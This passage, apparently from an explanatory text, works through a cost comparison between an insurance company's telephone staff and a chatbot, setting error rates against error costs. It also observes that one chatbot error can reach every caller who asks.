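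The insurance company could apply the same test. If its telephone staff give wrong answers to 12 percent of questions, 1,000 calls produce 120 errors and cost \$60,000, so even the unchecked chatbot would do better. If they get 3 percent wrong, the errors cost \$15,000, the same as the chatbot with every answer checked, before counting staff wages. The company would also have to consider that a chatbot can give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks, while one employee's misunderstanding affects only that employee's callers.
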